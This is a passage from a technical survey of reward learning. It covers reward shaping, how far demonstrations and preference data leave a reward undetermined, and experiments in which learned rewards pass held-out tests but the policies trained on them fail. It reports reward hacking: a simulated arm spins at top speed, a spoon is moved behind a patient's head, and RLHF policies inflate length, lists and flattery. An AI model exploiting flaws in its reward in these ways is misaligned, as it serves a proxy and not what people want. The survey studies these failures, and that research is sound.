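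$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same constant.

When rewards depend only on the state and action, shaping adds the expected value of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which is $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. In the two-state environment, a potential of −2 in both states adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the reward vector. A potential of 0 in state 0 and −2 in state 1 adds (0, −1, 2, 1). Every other shaping change is a linear combination of these two.

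Only shaping changes the reward without changing the differences in return between policies. The reward has four entries and the behavioural dimension is two, so these differences depend on only two combinations of the entries. That leaves 4 − 2 = 2 independent directions in which the reward can change without affecting them, and shaping accounts for both. In general, there are $|S||A|-|S|(|A|-1)=|S|$ such directions, one for each state's potential.

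The return in the two-state environment is $c+px+qy$, where $x$ is the s0a1 count and $y$ is the s1a1 count. Shaping changes only $c$. Someone who watches behaviour can at best learn $p$ and $q$, which are 4 and 0 for the reward (0, 3, 2, 1).

### Which policies the data cover

How the returns of two policies with visit counts $f$ and $f'$ compare depends on the reward vector $R$ only through the dot product $R\cdot(f-f')$. If a change to $R$ is orthogonal to every such difference within a set of policies, it alters none of the comparisons between them. These comparisons therefore reveal $R$ only along the differences in visit counts, which span at most $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ policies.

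If the agent's own policies can vary in a direction that the data do not cover, the learned reward has an arbitrary slope in that direction, and the agent will follow that slope.

Suppose the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 1) and the observer compares only $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$. These policies are at (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the plot, so comparing them tests only $q$. They tie, and the observer concludes that $q=0$ but learns nothing about $p$. The rewards (0, 4, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −4, 0, 0) all fit this result. Under them, the return of $\pi_{10}$ is respectively four above, equal to, and four below that of $\pi_{00}$. If the agent can follow only $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$, not knowing $p$ does no harm. If it can follow any policy and optimises (0, −4, 0, 0), it never takes action 1 in state 0, and its true return is 1 instead of 5.

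Comparing more policies helps only if they differ in the missing direction. Policies that always take action 0 in state 0 all lie on the line between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$, so comparing even a thousand of them reveals nothing about $p$, but adding the single policy $\pi_{10}$ reveals it.

The gap is harder to notice when two features always occur together. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1, 2 and 4, but every recorded run cleans both the attic and the bedroom or neither. Even if we know the exact return of each run, we can learn only the sum of the attic and bedroom values, which is 3. A reward that values the three rooms at 3, 0 and 4 therefore fits every record. A robot that optimises this reward and has time for two rooms cleans the attic and kitchen, which are worth 5 to the owner, instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 6.

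Fewer proxy rewards are safe when the agent can choose from more policies. Having more policies in the data helps the designer, however, because each new comparison can rule out candidate rewards but cannot add any.

### Why a tie is informative

A strict preference between two policies gives only the sign of $R\cdot(f-f')$. A tie gives its exact value, zero.

Suppose the observer sees how the owner ranks the four deterministic policies, but not their returns. If the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 1), the tie between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ gives $q=0$, and the preference for $\pi_{10}$ over $\pi_{00}$ gives $p>0$. Every reward that fits the ranking is then equivalent to the true one, even on policies that randomise. If the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), the ranking has no ties, so every direction in the 18° wedge between its two simplifications fits. Two rewards from this wedge can rank randomising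 policies differently, so a learned reward that fits the whole ranking may still be hackable.

These ties also restrict a designer who wants to simplify a reward. When they rule out every non-trivial simplification on a finite class, an observer who sees the ranking can recover the reward up to scale and shaping. For example, if an owner is indifferent between a clean kitchen and a clean attic plus bedroom, the observer learns that the kitchen is worth exactly as much as the other two rooms together, whereas a preference for the kitchen would show only that it is worth more.

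Variation in behaviour can show that a feature has no value. If recorded robots pass a table on both sides and the owner never minds, the learned reward must assign zero value to the choice of side. If they all pass on the left, any bonus or penalty for going left fits the records.

An observer who can offer gambles can also create a tie. Under (0, 3, 2, 2), $\pi_{01}$ has a return of 2, which is also the expected return of a gamble that follows $\pi_{10}$ with probability ¼ and $\pi_{00}$ otherwise. The observer can vary this probability until the owner is indifferent, which gives $q/p=1/4$ and closes the wedge.

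### What common kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity about the reward would remain with unlimited amounts of the kinds of data that designers actually use. Its rewards $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the next state as well as the state and action. This allows redistribution, which shifts reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Any change to the reward of an impossible transition also counts as redistribution.

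Two of the data sources are randomised policies. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards, and takes an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the action's value minus the best action's value and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. A maximum-entropy agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, so the values it assigns to actions take into account its own random behaviour later.

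Other sources are a person's choices between trajectories (complete records of a run) or between fragments of trajectories. In the noisy version, the odds of choosing one over another are $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their returns. In the noiseless version, the person always picks the one with the higher return.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | any change that keeps the set of optimal actions in every state |
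| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy choices between fragments | rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless choices between fragments | positive scale and impossible transitions; in some environments more, at most any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
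| Noiseless choices between whole trajectories | at least positive scale and everything in the noisy case |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over whole trajectories | exactly positive scale and everything in the noisy case |

The first row has a precise form. A new reward $R'$ has the same optimal actions if some function $\Psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

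for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. $\Psi$ is then the value of each state under the new reward. In the two-state environment, an observer who sees only that $\pi_{10}$ is the unique optimum learns that $p>0$ and $3q<p$. These conditions allow directions spanning about 108°, compared with 18° for the full ranking.

Demonstrations can leave the reward even more ambiguous than the full policy does, because an optimal expert may never visit some states. The reward in those states can take any values that would not make a detour into them worthwhile.

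A randomising expert is far more informative because it tries every action in every state, which gives the observer $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, as many as there are behavioural dimensions. If a maximum-entropy agent with a bonus weight of 1 takes action 1 in state 0 four times as often as action 0, it must value action 1 more by $\log 4\approx1.39$. But the observer cannot tell whether action 1 gives more immediate reward or leads to a better state, and shaping changes this division between present and future. With $\gamma=0.5$, for example, the agent would choose the same way if the immediate rewards were equal and the value of state 1 were 2.77 higher.

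Noise helps for a similar reason. If a person picks one trajectory over another 88% of the time, an observer can infer, at $\beta=1$, that its return is about 2 higher, whereas if the person always picked the better one, the observer would learn only which is better. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The observer also has to know $\beta$, since at $\beta=2$ the same 88% would mean a difference of about 1. Finite data limit the precision further. After 1,000 choices that split evenly, a 95% confidence interval at $\beta=1$ still allows a difference of about 0.12 in either direction, so the observer can conclude only that the returns are approximately equal.

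Fragments reveal more than whole trajectories because shaping does not cancel at the end of a fragment. A person can even reveal a single transition's reward directly by comparing that transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, though few people could make that comparison reliably.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

If the agent will stay in the environment that produced the data and will find an optimal policy, nearly all of these sources suffice, because shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all preserve the optimal actions. Skalse and colleagues identify noiseless trajectory comparisons as an exception. These comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes, which does not determine choices between gambles, as in the earlier example of a coin toss between points A and C. When transitions are random, optimal behaviour can depend on such choices.

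The condition "will find an optimal policy" is demanding. Suppose the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), with $p=4$ and $q=1$, and the learned reward has $p=1$ and $q=-10$. Both make $\pi_{10}$ optimal, so demonstrations of $\pi_{10}$ cannot distinguish them. But the learned reward ranks $\pi_{11}$ last, although the owner ranks it second. Training that stops early could settle on $\pi_{00}$, the owner's worst policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. Shaping and redistribution preserve it in a fixed environment. Data from a randomising expert who fits the assumed model are therefore enough to learn an unhackable reward, while data from an optimal expert are not.

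### When the environment changes

Subtracting (0, −1, 2, 1) twice from the true reward (0, 3, 2, 1) gives the shaped reward (0, 5, −2, −1). In the original environment, this lowers every return by 2, so no behaviour there distinguishes the two rewards. If a fault traps the agent in state 1 whatever it does, actions 0 and 1 earn 2 and 1 per step under the true reward, but −2 and −1 under the shaped reward. An agent maximising the shaped reward therefore picks action 1, and its true return from state 1 is 2 instead of 4.

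The shaping stopped cancelling because the reward (0, 5, −2, −1) was computed for the old transitions. Subtracting 2 twice from s1a0 was correct when that action led to state 0, but it no longer does. If the designer had written the shaping as a function of the next state, it would have adjusted to the fault and cancelled again at the same discount factor.

Rewards that depend on the next state have a different weakness, which Skalse and colleagues prove in their theorem on transfer. For any true reward, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any target value for each state and action, redistribution under the first set can produce a reward whose expected value under the second set equals the target for every state and action where the two sets differ. If the transition probabilities differ for every state and action, data from the first environment do not restrict the expected rewards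 in the second.

The proof solves two equations for each state and action. Suppose a delivery succeeds with probability 0.9 in training and 0.8 in deployment, and the owner values success at 1 and failure at 0. A learned reward of 2.8 for success and −16.2 for failure has the same expected value in training as the owner's reward, because 0.9 × 2.8 − 0.1 × 16.2 = 0.9. In deployment, the learned reward has an expected value of 0.8 × 2.8 − 0.2 × 16.2 = −1, so an agent that can stay idle for a reward of 0 stops delivering.

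The theorem covers every data source that an observer could in principle compute from the expected values of actions, including all the policies in the table. It does not cover noisy choices between fragments, because these determine the reward of each possible transition. However, even these choices do not determine the reward of a transition that was impossible in training but becomes possible in deployment.

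The result holds only if rewards can depend on the next state. If the reward is a function of state and action alone, redistribution is impossible and the remaining ambiguity is shaping, with one free number per state. That ambiguity is still enough for the fault above to cause harm, but it cannot produce arbitrary rewards. The theorem also requires rewards of unlimited size. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and 10% of the probability moves to other next states, an action's expected reward can shift by at most 0.2. The learned reward in the delivery example would exceed such a limit many times over. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a typical learning method would come close to the worst case.

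### Watching the same reward in several environments

Combining two data sources helps if each resolves an ambiguity that the other does not. In a fixed environment, however, most of the sources in the table have the same kinds of ambiguity. Adding a second environment helps more, because shaping takes a different form there.

In the trapped version of the two-state environment, both actions in state 1 have the same consequences, so an expert's choices there reveal the difference in immediate reward between the actions, unaffected by future value. We cannot infer this difference from choices in the original environment.

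Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem for maximum-entropy experts. First they describe all the rewards that fit one expert with policy $\pi$. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the randomness bonus, then for any function $v$ of the states exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal and gives the states the values $v$:

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The observer knows the first term and is free to choose $v$, which again leaves $|S|$ free numbers. Now let two experts pursue the same reward in environments with transition probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The pair of environments is value-distinguishing if the equations

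$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)w_2(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

force at least one of $w_1$ and $w_2$ to be constant. If so, any reward that fits both experts is unique up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can give identical results.

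Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this with an equivalent test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

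The left half of the matrix spans the shaping changes of the first environment, and the right half spans those of the second. The rank is $2|S|$ minus the number of independent changes that belong to both. A constant reward always belongs to both, so the rank is at most $2|S|-1$. For three experts, the corresponding condition is that a larger matrix has rank $3|S|-1$.

The test is simpler if the experts differ only in their discount factors. The differences $T_{a_1}-T_{a_j}$, stacked for all the other actions $a_j$, must have rank $|S|-1$. The two-state environment passes because both rows of the difference are (1, −1), which gives the required rank of 1. Two experts with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 therefore suffice to separate (0, 3, 2, 1) from (0, 4, 0, 0), which a single expert with a discount factor of 0.5 could not do.

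Rolland and colleagues checked the general condition on 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares when the experts faced different amounts of random slipping. In practice, though, transition probabilities have to be estimated, and a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. To allow for this, they show that the true matrix passes the test if the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error of each estimated transition matrix in spectral norm. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, this threshold is about $2.5\,\epsilon$.

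One expert can be enough to identify the reward if its task has a known end. Cao and colleagues consider a reward that stays the same at every step of a task with $T$ steps and a known final payoff. At the last step, the expert's choices reflect immediate reward alone, and its earlier choices then show how it values the states. Suppose the expert can reach every state at step $T-1$ from its starting state. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant exactly when different action sequences produce $|S|$ linearly independent vectors of expected discounted state visits. This is another form of the coverage rule, since more varied visit counts leave less of the reward hidden.

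### Features that no expert can influence

Some environments fail these tests. Suppose part of the state is exogenous, like the weather, so its future depends only on its own past and not on the agent's actions. An owner may care a lot about sunshine, but an expert who cannot affect it behaves the same way whatever reward it carries. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward in such an environment, even if the weather follows different patterns for each expert.

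Often the agent does not need that information either. The two observed environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits both experts also trains an optimal agent in the third. This holds exactly when adding an expert from the third environment raises the rank of the matrix by $|S|$, the number of unknown state values that come with that expert. A larger increase would mean that the new expert rules out some rewards that fit the first two.

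Experts' behaviour can leave the reward ambiguous and still be enough to predict optimal behaviour in a new environment. In a windy grid, the reward stays ambiguous because the wind pushes the agent around regardless of its actions. After four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and the recovered reward gave an optimal policy under a new pattern. The result was similar in an investment model with 400 states and random productivity shocks. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required for identification, but experts who faced shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict optimal behaviour under shocks of size 0.6.

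This protection lasts only while agents cannot affect the feature. If a later agent could change the weather, the reward assigned to the weather would matter, and the earlier data would give no information about that reward.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Observers who cannot get more data can assume more about the reward. If they assume it is a weighted sum of $d$ known, linearly independent features, they need to find only the $d$ weights. Rolland and colleagues add the features to the two-expert matrix. If some combination of features equals a constant reward, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2|S|+d-1$. If no combination does, a rank of $2|S|+d$ guarantees exact recovery. In the investment model, three features (sales, remaining capital and new investment) gave a rank of 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, so the reward could be recovered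 exactly. If the feature list omits a feature the experts value, the learned reward cannot include it.

Economists use a different assumption. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that their models of repeated choice, in which people receive private random shocks to the value of each option, are statistically indistinguishable from maximum-entropy experts when the shocks have a particular distribution. The economists' remedy is an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the analyst already knows and can set to zero. The expert's probability of taking the anchor then determines the value of every state through

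$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big]-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s),$$

where $a_s$ is the anchor in state $s$ and $\lambda$ is 1 in the lecture note. This equation has exactly one solution, and the rest of the reward follows from it.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction. This is true for behaviour in the same environment, but the anchor becomes a real assumption under transfer. If action 0 is the anchor in both states of the two-state environment and the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 1), the method returns (0, 4, 0, 0), because that is the only shaped version in which action 0 always earns zero. The two rewards agree at a discount factor of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

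Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. A single maximum-entropy expert then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if every potential $\Phi$ for which $\Phi(s)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')\mid s,a]$ does not depend on the action is constant. The two-state environment meets this condition. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the claim that it recovers a transferable reward relies on the same state-only assumption. Kang lists three further requirements: deterministic transitions, enough connections between states with data that cover them, and training that reaches an exact equilibrium. If any one of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

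Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, where every time step adds its own free potentials. Their first remedy is to find the reward that switches the fewest times. The algorithm works backwards from the final step, extends each interval until no constant reward can explain the expert's choices in it, and then starts a new one. It finds the minimum number of switches exactly, in polynomial time. Their second remedy is to find the reward with the fewest underlying features. This requires minimising the rank of a matrix, which they approximate with an easier convex problem.

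Both methods select from the rewards that fit the behaviour, and neither guarantees selecting the true one. The first finds the fewest switches that could explain the behaviour, but the expert's goals may have changed more often, and several rewards can explain the behaviour with that same number of switches.

### Finding the directions that remain open

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, two rewards lead a maximum-entropy expert to produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to the rewards of states and actions that the expert never visits (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The shaping can change from step to step, and the result also holds for tasks with infinitely many states and actions.

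For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the hidden directions come out of an ordinary calculation. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It equals

$$H=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[A_tA_t^{\top}\big],$$

where $A_t$ lists, for each feature, how much the action at step $t$ changes the expected future total of that feature compared with the policy's average action. A change in the weights is invisible exactly when $H$ maps it to zero. This happens when no action in any visited state affects the expected total of the corresponding combination of features. The sunshine in the earlier example is such a feature. These directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so a designer who knows the environment can compute them before the reward is known.

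The same matrix shows which directions are hard, but not impossible, to learn. If the environment is deterministic and the features can express the expert's reward, the variance of the estimate along a direction with curvature $h$ is about $\lambda/(nh)$ after $n$ demonstrations. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature therefore needs a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same precision. In practice, the estimate for a feature that the expert's actions barely affect may be as uncertain as the estimate for one they cannot affect at all.

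### Acting without knowing which reward is right

If several rewards remain, most methods pick one and optimise it as if it were true. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead propose choosing the action plan, or other object the designer needs, with the smallest worst-case loss across all the remaining rewards. They call this loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use.

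In the two-state environment, suppose the observer has seen only the tie between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$, and knows that $p$ lies between −4 and 4. An arbitrary guess of $p=-4$ leads to a policy with $x=0$, which loses 4 if $p$ is actually 4. A policy with $x=0.5$, such as choosing every action at random, loses at most 2, and no policy has a smaller maximum loss. The uninformativeness is therefore 2. If the observer also learns that $\pi_{10}$ is better than $\pi_{00}$, the loss falls to zero, because $\pi_{10}$ is best for every positive $p$ and the agent doesn't need to know the exact value.

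If the worst-case loss is small, the ambiguity hardly matters, but a large one gives the designer reason to collect more data in the missing directions before deployment. This loss can be hard to calculate, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only one use, estimating how strongly the target reward favours one policy over another. The guarantee also fails if the true reward is not among the candidates, which can happen when the expert does not behave as the model assumes. The identifiability theorems share this weakness. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so a method can narrow the candidates to a single reward that is wrong.

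## Experiments on learned rewards that fit the data and still go wrong

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data from people or experts who follow a known model. In practice, designers train a neural network, called a reward model, on a finite set of comparisons and test it on held-out comparisons. If it ranks most of those correctly, they train a policy to maximise the reward it assigns. Several experiments show that the policy can fail even when the reward model passes this test.

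### Models that match on held-out data

A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea in this form. Researchers already knew that a large network can fit the same data in many ways, but they had paid little attention to the consequences for deployed networks.

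D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. They checked that the copies did equally well on held-out examples. Then they gave each copy a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to probe one requirement, such as pictures with added noise for an image classifier. The copies performed differently on the stress tests in all four areas studied: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records.

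The spread between the copies matters because a uniform drop would point to a different problem. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous. A classifier trained on such photographs does best on held-out photographs if it relies on the ink, so every well-trained copy will rely on it, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, a model that relies on the right features would score just as well as one that relies on the wrong features, and chance decides which one the designer gets.

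In the cleaning robot example, the random seed can determine which rooms the robot cleans. Suppose again that every recorded run cleans both the attic and the bedroom or neither, and that a program learns the rooms' values from the returns by gradient descent, starting from random values. Each update then changes the attic's and bedroom's values by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the attic starts at 2 and the bedroom at −1, they end at 3 and 0. If they start at −1 and 1, they end at 0.5 and 2.5. Both results predict every held-out run perfectly. But a robot with time for only two rooms cleans the attic and kitchen under the first result, and the bedroom and kitchen, as the owner wants, under the second.

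### Why optimisation makes it worse

A policy chooses its own behaviour, whereas an image classifier has no influence on which pictures people show it. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. Equally accurate reward models tend to disagree about that behaviour because the data did not determine its value.

The effect is easy to calculate for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the $n$ answers tie under the true reward, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chosen answer is the one with the largest error. On average, the reward model overrates it by 0.56 for two answers, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.3 for 64. A second reward model with independent errors from the same distribution would not overrate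 it on average.

Reward-irrelevant variation gives the errors this much influence. When answers tie under the true reward, the error alone determines which one is selected, and a wider range of tied answers includes larger errors. When the answers differ in quality, selection depends on both quality and error, but the selected answer is still overrated on average.

### Robots with accurate rewards and failed policies

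Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, followed this process from the data to the final behaviour. They studied rewards learned from comparisons, whereas Pan and colleagues had studied proxies that designers wrote by hand. The main experiments use three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

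Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on each task's known true reward, then made it take random actions 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, which produced runs ranging from expert to fully random. They paired up all the runs and labelled the better one in each pair by its true return, so the labels in the main experiment contain no mistakes. The largest dataset has 324 runs and therefore 52,326 pairs. They trained a small neural network on the pairs to learn a reward, then optimised that reward with reinforcement learning for a million steps.

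For each amount of data, the table shows how often the learned reward ranked held-out pairs correctly and how often the policy trained on that reward succeeded at the task.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 94% correct, 4% success | 96%, 5% | 97%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89%, 6% | 96%, 44% | 98%, 60% | 99% |
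| Itch Scratching | 87%, 0% | 92%, 0.3% | 93%, 1% | 97% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The learned reward correctly ranked runs where the arm merely folded below runs where it reached the target. But in the training runs, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward, and the learned reward came to include a small bonus for speed. This bonus had little effect within the range of speeds in the data. The policy then reached speeds far outside that range, where the bonus outweighed the rest of the learned reward.

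In the Feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but in those runs the signed difference in position predicts the labels almost as well. The signed difference keeps changing in the same direction after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward was highest when the spoon was behind the patient's head.

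Test accuracy did not reveal these errors because the test pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training pairs. They contained no fast spinning and few cases where the spoon was behind the person's head.

### Irrelevant features, more data and larger networks

Tien and colleagues use the term "distractors" for inputs to the reward model that have no bearing on the true reward. In Reacher, only the position of the arm's tip relative to the target and the force of the action affect the true reward, but the standard input also includes the joint angles, the rotation speeds and the target's coordinates. When they removed these distractors step by step, performance rose almost linearly with the number removed, and removing them all improved the policy drastically.

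It also raised the accuracy on held-out pairs slightly, so the data contained some evidence that these features were irrelevant. In Feeding, removing the distractors made no clear difference. The spoon's position is a relevant feature that the network had used in the wrong way.

More pairs raised accuracy in every task. They also improved the policy considerably in Feeding but barely in Reacher, where the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%. The true return in Reacher was −13.3 with the smallest dataset, −11.9 with the medium one and −42.7 with the largest, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward. The coverage rule would predict this result for extra pairs of the same kind.

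Larger networks did not reliably help either. Results improved steadily with network size only for Feeding with the largest dataset. To see why, Tien and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on the set of states and actions used for the comparison. A network with three hidden layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than a smaller network on the data used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that optimisation produced (0.707 against 0.598).

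Noisy labels had a similar effect. In one test, the simulated labeller chose between runs at random, with odds favouring the better one, and mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. The reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were much worse. Across these experiments, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. In theory, noise of a known form makes a reward easier to identify, but that benefit evidently did not carry over to a flexible network trained on a limited set of runs.

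A reward model also fails if its inputs omit something the labeller cares about. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs in the Feeding task, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had every relevant feature. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so that information was needed to judge the behaviour but not to carry it out.

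### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers supplies the reward for a language model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how much the random seed matters in RLHF. The team trained T5, a language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They then made five reward models from each copy, using the same data but different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

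On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

The scores are more worrying than the different picks, which would be harmless if the summaries were equally good. Reward models from other initial runs scored the chosen summary much lower than the model that chose it did, as in the calculation for best-of-$n$ sampling. Models that shared an initial run agreed with each other more, so part of the error comes from the initial training rather than the comparisons. The gap remained as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. During RLHF the reward models' rankings drifted further apart, especially when Eisenstein and colleagues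 let the policy move far from its starting point.

If reward models err in different ways, averaging them should help. The average of five independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.45. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to compare summaries chosen by smaller ones with those of the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time, those chosen by an average of five models from one initial run won 87.3%, and those chosen by an average of five from different initial runs won 90%.

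Averaging several reward models does not correct an error that they all share. In a dataset of helpful dialogue, about 8% of the preferred answers and about 8% of the rejected ones were lists. After RLHF, the policies trained on three of the five reward models wrote lists about half the time, and so did the policy trained on the average of all five. For summaries, labellers had slightly preferred longer texts, and training on the average doubled the length of the summaries. Policies trained on reward models for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, which avoids mistakes by giving little information.

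*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that is best for the average reward. That is the right policy only if the reward models' errors average to zero.

The ink marks were a fault in the data, but reward models may also share errors when the data are not at fault. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so overall the labels did not favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy moves far from the data. Changing the seed can therefore reveal underspecification, but models that agree may still have extrapolated in the same unsupported way.

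### Length, format and style

Length is the best-known example of a feature that raises a response's reward without making the response better. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvements from RLHF. Developers have since tried to correct for length, and recent measurements are more mixed.

A raw correlation between length and reward is hard to interpret, since longer answers may also contain more. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The reward model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and its chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor. The figures support that, but we can't tell from them how much of the length effect arose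 because the longer answers were better.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by changing one feature at a time. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more like a list, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote those answers to remove the feature, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. For each feature, they took 100 pairs and compared the preferences of four reward models and three language-model judges with the majority preference of three people per pair.

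The models preferred the list in 89.5% of cases and the longer answer in 60.1%. Overall they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the amount of a feature and approval was slightly negative for people (−0.12) and clearly positive for a reward model (+0.36). Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50% for the reward models, and lowest for lists, at about 15%.

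Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, held correctness fixed as well. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and with a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). An older reward model based on the DeBERTa network did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

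The raw correlation between answer length and reward is misleading. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, still gave longer answers higher rewards on a broad set of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.27, although it penalised wordiness in the mathematics test.

Fein and colleagues also measured effects of wording, order and style in the same five reward models:

- Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
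- Moving the correct answer to a different place in a list of options changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model.
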